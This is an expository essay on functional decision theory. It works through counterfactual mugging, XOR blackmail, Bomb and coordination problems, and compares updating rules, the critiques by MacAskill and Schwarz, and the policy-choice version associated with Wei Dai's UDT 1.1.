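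There are two waking moments under tails and one under heads, so under the self-indication assumption, a common view of updating, Beauty should give tails a probability of two thirds. But an FDT agent also knows it will make the same decision at both awakenings, so it counts the winnings under tails twice. With both adjustments, it would stake up to $4 to win $1. Heads and tails are equally likely under the prior, and the agent wins $1 twice under tails and loses its stake once under heads, so any stake above $2 loses money on average. The forgetting step doesn't help, because the awakening does not depend on the bet.

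*Operationalizing FDT* discusses only a logical version of the mugging, in which a mathematical fact replaces the coin. Even with the ban on updating on observations, the agent does not pay unless it separately commits to disregard what it has worked out, because it still updates to some extent on logical arguments.

### XOR blackmail

In counterfactual mugging, the agent's output has no effect on what it observes. In XOR blackmail, the observation depends on both the output and a background fact. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both.) Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who has heard a rumor that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true. It then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these holds:

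- she has no termites, and she would pay on receiving the letter
- she has termites, and she would refuse on receiving the letter

The predictor is infallible, and the agent receives the letter, which explains all this. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that she should refuse, since her response to the letter does not affect whether she has termites.

An EDT agent pays. Given the letter, paying would mean she has no termites and refusing would mean she has them, so she would much rather learn that she had paid. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she still pays even if she knows exactly how she will choose.

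The problem comes from Soares and Fallenstein, who call it evidential blackmail and use larger sums. Their agent trades on the stock market and assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher asks it for $100 million on the same terms. If the agent is disposed to pay, the researcher can send the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. Under the prior, being disposed to pay costs the agent $100.2 million on average, while being disposed to refuse costs it $0.6 million, all from the scandal.

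For the termite version, suppose that the agent's prior probability of termites is 1%. (Yudkowsky and Soares leave this number open, and the rankings below hold for any value strictly between 0 and 1.) An agent that never conditions compares two expected losses:

- pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990
- refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

She refuses. In her hypothetical for paying, the letter arrives only if the house is sound, and then she loses $1,000 for nothing.

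The letter is downstream of the output node, so an agent following the forgetting rule forgets it, arrives at the same two sums and refuses too. She must also forget anything she inferred from the letter. If she knows that she refuses, she can infer from the letter that she has termites. If she kept that conclusion, she would expect to lose $1,000,000 whether she paid or not.

An agent pays if she conditions on the letter's arrival after setting her output. If she sets the output to "pay" and then discards every case in which the letter does not arrive, only cases without termites remain, so she loses $1,000. If she sets it to "refuse" and does the same, only cases with termites remain, so she loses $1,000,000. Her probability of termites is 0 in the first hypothetical and 1 in the second, although her output does not affect the termites.

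MacDermott and colleagues write that updateful FDT and EDT "intuitively disagree" about XOR blackmail, which seems to conflict with this result. In the usual reading of Pearl's notation, the condition applies after the intervention, and an agent following their formula for updateful FDT pays, as an EDT agent does. The two theories would disagree if the updateful FDT agent conditioned before intervening, so MacDermott and colleagues may have had that order in mind.

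An agent who first conditions on the letter refuses to pay, but how strong her reason is depends on her credence, before the letter came, that she would pay.

| Prior credence that she would pay | Chance of termites, given the letter | Expected loss if she pays | Expected loss if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | $10,990 | $10,000 |
| 1% | 50% | $500,500 | $500,000 |
| 0% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

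The chance of termites is the same in both hypotheticals, and paying only adds a cost when the house is sound. But if she was certain that she would refuse, the letter proves that she has termites. If her function had returned "pay", the letter would not have come, and she would still have lost $1,000,000. The two options tie, so the rule gives her no reason to refuse, even though she was certain that she would.

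CDT agents also refuse to pay, but they imagine a different result of paying. If a CDT agent with termites and a letter is asked what would have happened if she had paid, she will answer, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, that she would still have received the letter and still have had termites. In that hypothetical, the infallible predictor has made a mistake. An FDT agent answers that the letter would never have arrived.

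### The results side by side

| Rule | Transparent boxes, on seeing B full | Counterfactual mugging, after tails | XOR blackmail, on receiving the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Never condition | takes only B | pays | refuses |
| 2. Condition last | takes both | refuses | pays |
| 3. Condition first | takes only B if its prior credence in doing so is above about 1%, otherwise takes both | refuses | refuses (a tie if it was certain that it would refuse) |
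| 4. Forget downstream | takes only B | refuses | refuses |

Yudkowsky and Soares give the answers for never conditioning in the transparent boxes and blackmail problems. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* gives the calculation that favors paying Omega. MacDermott and colleagues give the two-boxing result for conditioning last. *Operationalizing FDT* covers the hitchhiker problem, which has the same structure as the transparent boxes. The other entries are new calculations from the four definitions, including all the results for conditioning first and its 1% threshold.

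Conditioning last gives the same answers as EDT in all three problems. No arrows lead into the output node in these models, so setting the node removes no arrows and has the same effect as conditioning on it. The agent then also conditions on its observation, as an EDT agent does.

### The rule in the paper

Under Equation (4), the agent never conditions on what it has seen. Instead, Yudkowsky and Soares write, FDT "responds to observation by changing which node it intervenes upon". The paper's two ambiguous passages would lead to other rules. Fiona would condition last if the stray "Obs = full" were kept, and first if she had already updated P.

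Neither fits the results that Yudkowsky and Soares report. An agent that conditioned last would take both transparent boxes and pay the XOR blackmailer, and Fiona does neither. If she conditioned first, her choice between the boxes would depend on her prior probability of taking only one. Yudkowsky and Soares work out her choice without that probability, and they criticize EDT because an EDT agent's choices depend on her priors in a way that Fiona's do not.

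Another of their examples, mechanical blackmail, also counts against conditioning first. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a damaging secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the agent, unless the agent pays $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but with probability 0.0009 she wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. By the prior, a disposition to refuse costs $900 on average and a disposition to pay costs $1,000. So Fiona refuses, even with the letter in her hand and even though she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. (If the chance of a mistake were above 0.1%, she would pay. The paper's figure of "0.011%" for such a case is evidently a misprint.)

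An agent that conditioned on the letter first, and had been sure it would refuse, would infer the mistake from the letter, treat it as fixed, and pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. It would refuse only if it had been at least about 90% confident that it would pay, so it would tend to do the opposite of what it had expected.

The paper's examples do not distinguish never conditioning on observations from forgetting only the values downstream of the agent's output. The two rules agree in the transparent boxes, the hitchhiker and both kinds of blackmail, because what the agent sees there is downstream of its output. They differ in counterfactual mugging, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss. Someone who would not give Omega the money could therefore adopt the forgetting rule and still accept all the paper's verdicts. That would be a different theory from the paper's, however, because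 equation (4) does not have the agent condition on anything it has seen, even things its output did not influence. An agent that follows the equation as printed hands over the $100 after seeing the coin land tails.

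## The objection that functional decision theory ignores known facts

An agent that gives Omega $100 after seeing the coin land tails knows that it will get nothing in return. Some philosophers think that choices of this kind show FDT to be mistaken. Their objection has two premises:

1. One should judge an act by its results in the situation the agent knows it is in.
2. FDT sometimes tells an agent to choose an act when the agent knows that another available act would turn out better in that situation.

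If both are true, doing what FDT recommends is sometimes irrational. The objection applies to every version that evaluates options by the prior. It also applies to the rule of forgetting downstream values, if the agent has to forget the observation that makes an act look bad.

The philosopher William MacAskill states the first premise precisely in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), as a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each action would yield should choose the action that yields the most. MacAskill holds that any plausible decision theory must agree. One might object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. He answers that a person gives probability 1 to her evidence, and that a very similar principle could be written for agents who are nearly certain.

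### Bomb

MacAskill's main example is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never again face a predicted choice, so she can't benefit later from a reputation for taking Left.

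CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and live. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left, fully aware that it will kill her.

To check this with equation (4), let L be the dollar value of her life, and suppose the predictor simulated how she would respond to seeing the bomb. If she finds Left empty, she takes it for free. A trillion trillion is 10²⁴.

| Response to seeing the bomb | Predictor right | Predictor wrong (1 in 10²⁴) | Expected loss |
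|---|---|---|---|
| take Left | Left is empty: $0 | Left has the bomb: L | L / 10²⁴ |
| take Right | Left has the bomb, so she pays: $100 | Left is empty: $0 | just under $100 |

Under the prior, taking Left is better if L is less than about $10²⁶. If she values her life at $10 million, taking Left has an expected loss of $10⁻¹⁷. She can't avoid this result by treating her death as infinitely bad, because Yudkowsky and Soares require utilities that always give a finite expected utility.

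The error rate doesn't have to be so extreme. An FDT agent who values her life at $10 million takes Left whenever the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 cases. But the extreme numbers may influence people's reactions. A commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, although this has nothing to do with FDT. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. An FDT agent then takes Left if the error rate is below about 9%, but she still loses $1,000 when she knows that she could have lost only $100.

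Bomb is a harder case for FDT than the transparent boxes. An agent who sees a full box and leaves the $1,000 behind gets the million that her policy made likely. An FDT agent who sees the bomb has a policy that would almost always have saved her $100, but because the predictor has made a mistake about her, following the policy kills her and she gets none of its benefit.

Another commenter notes that the description of Bomb does not say what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, the predictor learned only how the agent responds to an empty box. Her response to a bomb then has no effect on the prediction, so an FDT agent pays for Right like other agents. The objection therefore works only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb, as the table assumes.

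### Blackmail, empty boxes and fathers

Schwarz had already made the objection in his 2018 review, *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his blackmail case, someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and the victim is certain he will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks the victim would be insane not to pay. Under FDT, the victim should refuse because people who refuse seldom receive such threats, but Schwarz considers this irrelevant to someone who has already received one.

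The objection applies equally to mechanical blackmail, where an FDT agent refuses to pay $1,000 although she knows that refusing will now cost her $1,000,000. She refuses as long as the blackmailer's error rate, the chance of wrongly threatening someone who would refuse, is below 0.1%. If the blackmailer also fails to threaten people who would pay, at the same rate, the threshold drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,001. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case in which she pays, but the error rate they give is misprinted. They must mean 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100 on average.

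In general, an FDT agent refuses to pay if the blackmailer's error rate is below the demand divided by the damage. If Schwarz's victim stands to lose $1,000,000, he refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. A commenter on the review objected in 2022 that FDT does recommend paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz agreed that it may, but replied that the blackmailer could still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing. He is right because the threshold is never zero, and one such case is enough for his objection to FDT.

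An earlier commenter argued that the cases in which CDT does better are logically impossible, because a perfect blackmailer would never threaten someone who would refuse. On this view, an FDT agent never has to choose the worse act. Schwarz replied that he had meant the predictors in all his cases to be fallible.

Schwarz also mentions an agent who sees that the box for the million is empty. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the transparent boxes, an FDT agent then takes both boxes, because the predictor considers only what she would do if she saw a full box. Suppose instead that a 99% accurate predictor fills the box if and only if it predicts that she would leave the $1,000 behind if she saw the box empty. If she would leave it, her expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990, since she can take both boxes when the million is there without affecting the prediction. If she would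 take it, her expected winnings are $11,000. An FDT agent who finds the box empty therefore leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing.

In a more ordinary example, which a commenter proposed and Schwarz restated, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that before paying him, she worked out what he should do on Friday according to FDT. The answer was that he should return the $9, which amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of the $10 she would otherwise have given him. Calculated from the prior, before Fred updates on having received $20, he ends up with $11 if he returns the money and $10 if he doesn't. So if he follows FDT, he takes $9 out of a wallet that he knows contains $20 and gets nothing for it.

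In Schwarz's Procreation case, someone knows that having children would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Suppose he values a good life at 100, a miserable one at 60 and nonexistence at 0, and that he would not exist with probability s if FDT recommended against having children. Having children is then worth 60 and not having them 100 × (1 − s), so FDT recommends having children if s is above 40%. He would be doing so to secure his own existence, even though he already knows that he exists.

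One reply is that FDT does not recommend having children in this case, because the father's choice was different. A commenter argues that the father had no corresponding reason to have children unless his own existence depended on his choice in the same way. Schwarz responds that the son needs only some reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. Whether one output determines both choices depends on what counts as the same function, which is harder to decide for a father and son than for an agent and a predictor that simulates the agent.

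### Hummus and avocado

If FDT evaluates options by the prior, it may seem to give the wrong answer in everyday choices as well. MacAskill imagines someone who thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He argues that the avocado sandwich has the higher expected utility by her prior, so under FDT she should choose the one she likes less.

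Abram Demski, who counts himself among FDT's defenders, replies that the objection mistakes what the prior evaluates. It evaluates policies, which map the agent's information to actions, so a policy can choose hummus if she learns she likes hummus better and avocado if she learns she likes avocado better. Suppose her prior probability of liking avocado better was 70%, and the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. Always choosing avocado is then worth 0.7 and always choosing hummus 0.3, but choosing whichever she turns out to like better is worth 1. Equation (4) also gives the right answer without comparing whole policies. Once she learns that she likes hummus better, she chooses her output for that observation. Choosing hummus there adds 0.3 to her expected utility, and choosing avocado adds nothing.

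Demski's reply denies the second premise for choices like this one, since FDT recommends the sandwich that she knows she prefers. It also shows how far the objection extends. Suppose that the agent's response to one observation doesn't affect how likely any observation is, or what happens after a different one. The expected utility of a policy π is then

EU(π) = Σₓ P(x) · E(V | Obs = x, Act = π(x))

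Each term in the sum depends on the agent's action after just one observation. For each observation, the best policy therefore takes the action with the highest expected utility given that observation, just as an agent would if it updated and then maximized the same quantity. P(x) doesn't change which action is best after x, because it multiplies the value of every action by the same number.

In Bomb, this reasoning fails because the probability of seeing the bomb depends on how the agent would respond to it. That probability is 1 in 10²⁴ if the agent would take Left and almost 1 if it would take Right. In counterfactual mugging, the probability of tails is always one half, but the agent's payoff after heads depends on what it would do after tails. FDT can recommend an act that the agent knows to be worse only if the agent's choice is linked in a similar way to a situation other than the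 one it is in.

### Counting the case at its prior probability

Demski accepts that FDT recommends Left in Bomb, but he thinks one should judge an act by its expected utility under the prior that defines the problem, not only by its results in the known situation. The predictor in Bomb errs once in a trillion trillion cases, so in his view the case in which she has erred should count for only a trillion-trillionth of the total. He compares the critic to a gambler who accepts a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational.

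But a gambler has nothing left to decide once the dice have fallen, whereas the agent in Bomb has yet to choose a box. The agent is closer to a gambler who can still refuse to pay after losing. Another commenter, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper, describes such a bet. A good predictor offers the agent $2 for calling a coin toss correctly, in return for $1 if the agent is wrong. Nobody can enforce either payment, and the predictor pays only if it predicts that the agent would pay after losing. Guaranteed Payoffs requires the agent to refuse after losing, so an agent that follows this principle gains nothing, while one that would pay gains 50 cents on average.

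The commenter's example shows that it is useful to be an agent that pays, but not that paying is rational after a loss, unless one already thinks the agent's chance of winning should still count. MacAskill doesn't find it compelling to judge a decision by how well the agent does in possible worlds she is not in. He adds that CDT and EDT could also do well by that standard, depending on which worlds one chooses. The commenter answers that an agent should do well from the "natural" starting point of a problem, before the prediction. The description of Bomb supplies that starting point and the error rate. Outside such examples, a defender of FDT has to say which of an agent's earlier states of belief is the natural one.

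Demski also argues that ordinary game theory leads to the same recommendation, because it can represent Bomb as a tree with a single player. First the simulated agent responds to a bomb, then chance determines whether the predictor gets the result right, and finally the real agent faces the boxes. A strategy assigns one response to seeing a bomb, so the simulated and real agents make the same move. Calculated from the start of the tree, the average loss is L / 10²⁴ for taking Left and almost $100 for taking Right. This calculation doesn't require imagining that a mathematical function has a different output.

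Demski says that CDT's recommendation comes from an additional requirement, subgame-optimality, that a strategy should also be the best from each later point in the tree. At the last point in Bomb, taking Left kills the agent and taking Right costs her $100. Left is the best strategy in the tree in a well-defined sense, but someone who accepts MacAskill's principle has a reason to add this requirement. Demski's stated aim is to show that FDT does the optimal thing in some coherent sense, "whether or not one agrees with it."

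In Parfit's hitchhiker, as several commenters point out, anyone who pays the driver after reaching the city also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, since by then she is certain that paying will only cost her $1,000. If paying is rational, the principle is false. MacAskill and Schwarz can consistently reply that paying is irrational too, but then they can't rely only on the intuition that one should do what is best in the known situation, because many people have the opposite intuition about the hitchhiker. Schwarz says of his blackmail case that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

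### Whether the agent knows that she is real

Some defenders of FDT argue that the agent in Bomb doesn't know that taking Left will turn out worse. If the predictor simulated her seeing a bomb, the simulated agent had the same evidence that the real one has now, so the real one can't be sure which she is. If she is the simulation, choosing Left burns nobody and leads the predictor to leave that box empty.

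The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives two answers in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). The first is that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent can tell from being conscious that she is not the simulation. But an agent who bases her choice on being conscious is using information that the simulation lacks, so the simulation may predict her less accurately. The second answer is that a self-interested simulation would care about what happens to itself, not to the real agent.

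One commenter on MacAskill's critique, who prefers to discuss the case in terms of UDT, thinks this second point makes a version of the objection succeed. A selfish agent can reason that if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, Left will burn her, so she should take Right. UDT can't represent such selfishness, because its utility function ranks possible histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The commenter considers this a problem for people, who plausibly have such selfish values, but not for AI systems, which one could build without them.

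Equation (4) recommends Left whenever the prediction depends on the agent's output when she sees the bomb, even if she is certain that she is real. A predictor might work out that output without running a simulation. The reply may make the recommendation easier to accept, but only if the predictor runs one.

### Acts and policies as different questions

The two sides may be answering different questions. MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which says what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, a method for choosing acts. In chess, checkmate is the criterion for winning, but a good player chooses moves by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT and EDT are meant as criteria of rightness for acts. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask how much utility an agent would get over time by running a given theory, which is a question about procedures. MacAskill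 concludes that FDT is "not playing the same game" as its supposed rivals.

His own proposal is global causal decision theory, which assesses acts, characters, rules and anything else by their expected causal effects. He can therefore say that the right sort of person cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, at least if others can tell what sort of person she is, while the right act is to defect. He says something similar about blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker. He still judges an act by its results in the known situation, and he denies that an act is rational whenever it comes from the best disposition.

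Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to the value of a disposition when they write that supporters of all three theories would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that whether a parent would be glad depends on what the world is like and what the parent knows. If long-dead predictors had filled some opaque boxes, and he knew what was inside but his daughter did not, he would hope that she followed CDT and took both.

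Bentham's Bulldog makes the same distinction in the 2026 essay, with an example meant to show how much the two assessments can differ. Everyone in the world is put to sleep, and a predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes the agent only if it predicts that she will painfully cut off her own leg thirty years later. This disposition is worth having if losing the leg is less than about 99.9% as bad as never waking up. But after thirty years the agent is certainly awake, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be crazy for her to cut off the leg. On this view, decision theory is about which decisions are sensible, while the questions of which dispositions to have and how to program an AI are separate.

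Demski agrees that the theories differ over what a decision problem is. If someone described Bomb only as a choice between burning to death and paying $100, CDT and EDT agents would treat it as the same problem, but an FDT agent would treat it as a different one because the description leaves out the prior. But he doesn't accept that the two assessments can simply coexist. He thinks the best decision procedures should follow the best policies, which should take the best actions. He says that carefully distinguishing these levels clarifies this claim but doesn't refute it.

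He also uses global CDT to argue against MacAskill. Global CDT can assess the output of an algorithm on a given input. If changing that output also changes what a predictor running the same algorithm does, the best output for someone who sees the bomb is "Left". But under global CDT the best act is still to take Right, and the agent has only one choice to make, so she can't do both. MacAskill can say that she should follow the assessment of the act, but this is exactly what an FDT agent disputes.

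Some people sympathetic to FDT have recently accepted the division and treat the theory as an account of commitments. Everyone agrees that binding oneself before a prediction can be beneficial, so a person could resolve now to act in every future problem as she would have wanted to bind herself to act. If she keeps this resolution, she takes Left in Bomb. This view avoids the objection by giving up the claim that taking Left is rational. It works well if the resolution leaves her unable to take Right, because then she has no decision left to make. If she can still take Right, she has to decide whether to keep her resolution, knowing that keeping it will kill her and breaking it would cost $100.

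## Choosing a whole policy: the version the authors prefer

Demski defends FDT as a theory that evaluates policies, but equation (4) compares actions for one observation. The equation relies on the agent's prior beliefs about how it would respond to any other observation. Yudkowsky and Soares say in two footnotes that they prefer a version that compares whole policies. The two versions can recommend different acts when the best response to one observation depends on how the agent would respond to another.

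### Setting every output at once

In the policy version, the agent first finds the best policy by its prior and then applies that policy to what it has observed:

π* = argmax_π E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲) = π))

action taken = π*(x)

Yudkowsky and Soares write A for the finite set of possible actions and X for the set of possible observation histories, which may be infinite. Equation (4) returns a member of A, while the maximization in the policy version returns a function from X to A. This function is like a table that lists an action for every observation history, and the agent looks up the action for x.

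In Fiona's graph for the transparent boxes, this adds one node, Policy, with arrows to Output(full) and Output(empty). Setting Policy to "take only B if it is full, take both if it is empty" sets both output nodes, and the rest of the graph works as before. Fiona no longer needs q, her probability of taking both boxes on seeing B empty, because each policy specifies what she would do in that case.

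The agent knows x when it does the calculation, but it doesn't need x to find the best policy, so x appears only once in the formula. Writing FDT(P, G, x)(x) instead would create a separate node for each observation. An agent that saw a full box would set the node FDT(P̲, G̲, full) to a whole policy, while an agent that saw an empty box would set a different node, FDT(P̲, G̲, empty). The node for a full box would control only what the agent does when the box is full. Unless someone drew arrows from one node to the other, the other rows of its table would change nothing, and the rule would give the same answers as equation (4). Yudkowsky and Soares call the node FDT(−) when they describe the policy version, which fits a node that isn't tied to any particular observation.

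Leaving x out also matters when several policies tie for best. The agent then needs a tie-breaking rule that does not depend on x, such as taking the first policy in alphabetical order. Otherwise, the agent might follow one of the tied policies after one observation and another after a different observation, and the resulting combination of actions might not be one of the best policies.

The policy version requires many more comparisons than equation (4). With two actions and 100 possible observations, the agent must compare 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰, instead of two actions. However, McAllister points out that an algorithm that remembers the best mapping doesn't need to calculate expected utility again when an input arrives.

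If there are infinitely many possible observations, there may be no best policy. Suppose the observations are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the agent must say yes or no after each one. A predictor examines the agent's policy, finds the first observation n at which the agent would say yes, and pays 1 − 1/n. It pays nothing if the agent would never say yes. Waiting for one more observation always pays slightly more, so every policy is worse than some other. Equation (4) always has an answer because there are only finitely many actions to compare, but in this problem the answer depends on what the agent expects it would do after other observations.

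### Which version the authors meant

In the first of the two footnotes, number 7, just after the general formula for expected utility, Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents compare policies in their "preferred formalization". They say this makes a difference in "certain multi-agent dilemmas" but not in the paper. In footnote 16, in the discussion of mechanical blackmail, they describe the procedure. The agent intervenes on the FDT node to choose a policy, then applies that policy to her inputs. They add that they set the distinction aside "for ease of exposition", so equation (4) is a simplification of the theory they hold.

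They are right that the simplification doesn't affect the paper's own examples. In Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent makes no relevant observation, so a policy is just an action. In both blackmail problems, only the response to the letter matters. In the transparent-box problem, two responses matter, but the better choice for each doesn't depend on the other.

Readers have nonetheless taken the equation for the whole theory. One LessWrong contributor used a dilemma about a guard and an inmate to argue that FDT does not endorse itself, and learned of footnote 7 only when someone quoted it in reply. In a 2018 LessWrong discussion, *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, a commenter called the paper a "downgrade" from Dai's theory on the grounds that it leaves out the choice of policies, which the commenter had always assumed "as a matter of common sense" when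 writing about UDT. Another participant replied by quoting both footnotes.

The name "FDT" also had a wider meaning than either version. Rob Bensinger, who relayed comments by Soares to the 2018 discussion, says there that it originally referred to the whole family of views resembling UDT. By his account, "UDT" seemed less likely to catch on and had come to mean many different things. Someone had also described UDT to him as FDT plus a theory of anthropics (how to reason about one's own place in the world), and a separate name for the FDT part would let people evaluate it independently. He adds that some people had started using "FDT" only for the members of the family most like CDT, because the paper explains the idea in terms close to CDT.

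Other evidence supports the broad reading. Soares and Levinstein call FDT a generalization of Dai's theory, although Dai disagrees with the emphasis on causal-style graphs. Yudkowsky and Soares say in another footnote that some functional decision theorists don't fully endorse the paper's equations. In this broad sense, equation (4) and the policy version are both forms of FDT, and a counterexample to one need not count against the other.

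### How Wei Dai made the same change

Dai had already made this change to his own theory. *Towards a New Decision Theory* presents UDT 1.0, which chooses an output only for the input it has received. In February 2010 he published a correction, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, which introduced UDT 1.1.

McAllister's notation makes the difference easy to see. E is one way all the programs the agent cares about might run, and U(E) is the utility of E. M, which Dai calls the agent's mathematical intuition, assigns a probability to each E.

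- Version 1.0 returns the output Y that maximizes Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E).
- Version 1.1 finds the mapping f* that maximizes Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E), and then returns f*(X).

In version 1.0 the agent supposes that its algorithm returns Y on the input X, while in version 1.1 it supposes that its algorithm implements the entire mapping f.

Dai explained that he had often described UDT as finding the best function from inputs to outputs, even though it chose only one output under his formal definition. He does this in the 2009 post, in an example where an AI states the probability of drawing a red ball from an urn. Dai suggests that the AI could search over policies by generating random functions from histories to predictions, calculating the average score of each, and keeping the best. A comment below the post describes a similar procedure, in which the AI imagines that its creator had drawn up a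 giant lookup table with the best output for every input, and returns the entry for the input it has received.

He had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would automatically produce the best function. He expected the algorithm to coordinate with itself because it accounts for logical correlations between its instances. He then found an apparent counterexample, in which two identical agents with the same preferences receive different inputs and need to give different outputs.

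A one-agent game described on LessWrong illustrates the problem. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and the agent gets nothing if the two choices differ. An agent using version 1.1 always takes $20, while one using version 1.0 may take $10, depending on its prior.

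The relevant part of the prior is the agent's beliefs about its own choices. Suppose it has seen heads and gives probability p to choosing $20 on tails. Choosing $20 is then worth $20p and choosing $10 is worth $10(1 − p), so it chooses $20 only if p is above one third. An agent that thinks it has a 25% chance of choosing $20 on either side of the coin will choose $10 whichever side it sees.

### Best overall and best one output at a time

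The relation between the two versions is easy to prove. Let W(π) be the expected utility of a policy π under the prior, and let π[x→a] be the policy that returns a on observation x and agrees with π on every other observation.

Suppose that π* is a best policy, so that W(π*) ≥ W(π) for every policy π. Then for every observation x and every action a,

W(π*) ≥ W(π*[x→a])

because π*[x→a] is itself one of the policies that π* is at least as good as. So the action that a best policy assigns to any observation is also the best action there, or tied for best, as long as the other outputs stay fixed. If an agent is certain that its other outputs follow π*, equation (4) therefore recommends the action that π* assigns, barring ties.

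The converse is false, as the coin game shows. Suppose the agent's policy is to choose $10 whichever way the coin lands. Changing only the output for heads, or only the output for tails, makes the two choices differ and reduces the payoff from $10 to nothing. Each output is therefore the best one given the other, but choosing $20 in both cases pays twice as much. The agent can reach that better policy only by changing both outputs together, and equation (4) changes one at a time.

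Economists know this distinction from the theory of teams, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). A team consists of people who want the same thing but have different information, such as one firm's salespeople in different cities. Each member follows a rule that assigns an action to each thing the member might learn. A set of rules is person-by-person optimal if no member can improve the team's expected payoff by changing only their own rule. Every optimal set of rules has this property, but so do some inferior ones. To apply the theory to a single agent, one can treat each possible observation as a team member who chooses one output.

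Radner also proved that the converse holds under certain conditions. The main one is that the team's payoff is a smooth, concave function of its members' actions, like a rounded hill with a single top. A climber on such a hill who can't go higher by stepping north, south, east or west is already at the top. The coin game doesn't meet this condition because there is nothing between its two choices.

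### Two rooms

The 2018 discussion contains a coordination problem much like Dai's. Two people wake up in different rooms, one red and one blue, and each has to press button A or button B. If they press different buttons, both get $100; otherwise, neither gets anything. Suppose they have the same decision function, prior and graph, so they differ only in the color they see.

There are four policies. The two that assign the same button to both rooms pay nothing, and the two that assign different buttons pay $100. An agent that follows the policy version finds the two winning policies tied, so it uses its rule for ties to select one, say "A if red, B if blue". The person in the other room does the same calculation from the same prior and selects the same policy. Since they see different colors, they press different buttons and both get $100.

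Under equation (4), the person in the red room sets only Output(red). If b is her probability that Output(blue) is A, pressing A is worth $100(1 − b) and pressing B is worth $100b, so she presses the button that she thinks the other person is less likely to press. The person in the blue room reasons the same way about Output(red). The result therefore depends on what each person expected their shared decision function to output for the other room.

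| Prior expectation | Pressed in the red room | Pressed in the blue room | Each person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with probability 60% in each room | B | B | $0 |
| A with probability 40% in each room | A | A | $0 |
| A with probability 50% in each room, ties go to A | A | A | $0 |
| A in the red room, B in the blue room | A | B | $100 |

An agent with no reason to associate a button with a color will have the same expectation for both rooms, so it will fail. The expectation in the bottom row leads to success, but equation (4) does not provide it. Anyone who gives the agent that expectation has already solved the coordination problem for it.

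Taking account of logical correlation doesn't help here either. The agent might reason that it thinks the same way in both rooms and will therefore press the same button in both. If it represents this with an arrow between the output nodes, pressing A leads to two As and pressing B to two Bs, and both are worth nothing. The same arrow would solve the coin game, because $20 twice is better than $10 twice. Correlation can lead an agent to coordinate on doing the same thing, which may be why Dai expected it to be enough, but it can't determine which of two copies should do something different.

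In the two rooms, Fiona's choice under equation (4) depends entirely on her prior about her own behavior. This makes it awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares to criticize EDT on the grounds that an EDT agent's choices depend on her priors in a way that Fiona's do not. LessWrong's article also describes a UDT agent's probabilities for its own actions as an important input to its calculation. The policy version doesn't need this input, because every option fixes all the agent's outputs.

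### Whether it takes several agents

The two-room example involves two people, so it fits the footnotes' claim that the difference arises in dilemmas with several agents. Footnote 16 includes the qualification "so far as we can tell" in its claim that the difference matters only in such dilemmas. When the commenter in the 2018 discussion said this was wrong, Soares replied that he didn't know of any case that required choosing policies but didn't involve some kind of coordination among agents. He added that he and others had once credited policy choice with much that actually comes from not updating, such as FDT agents' refusal to pay blackmailers.

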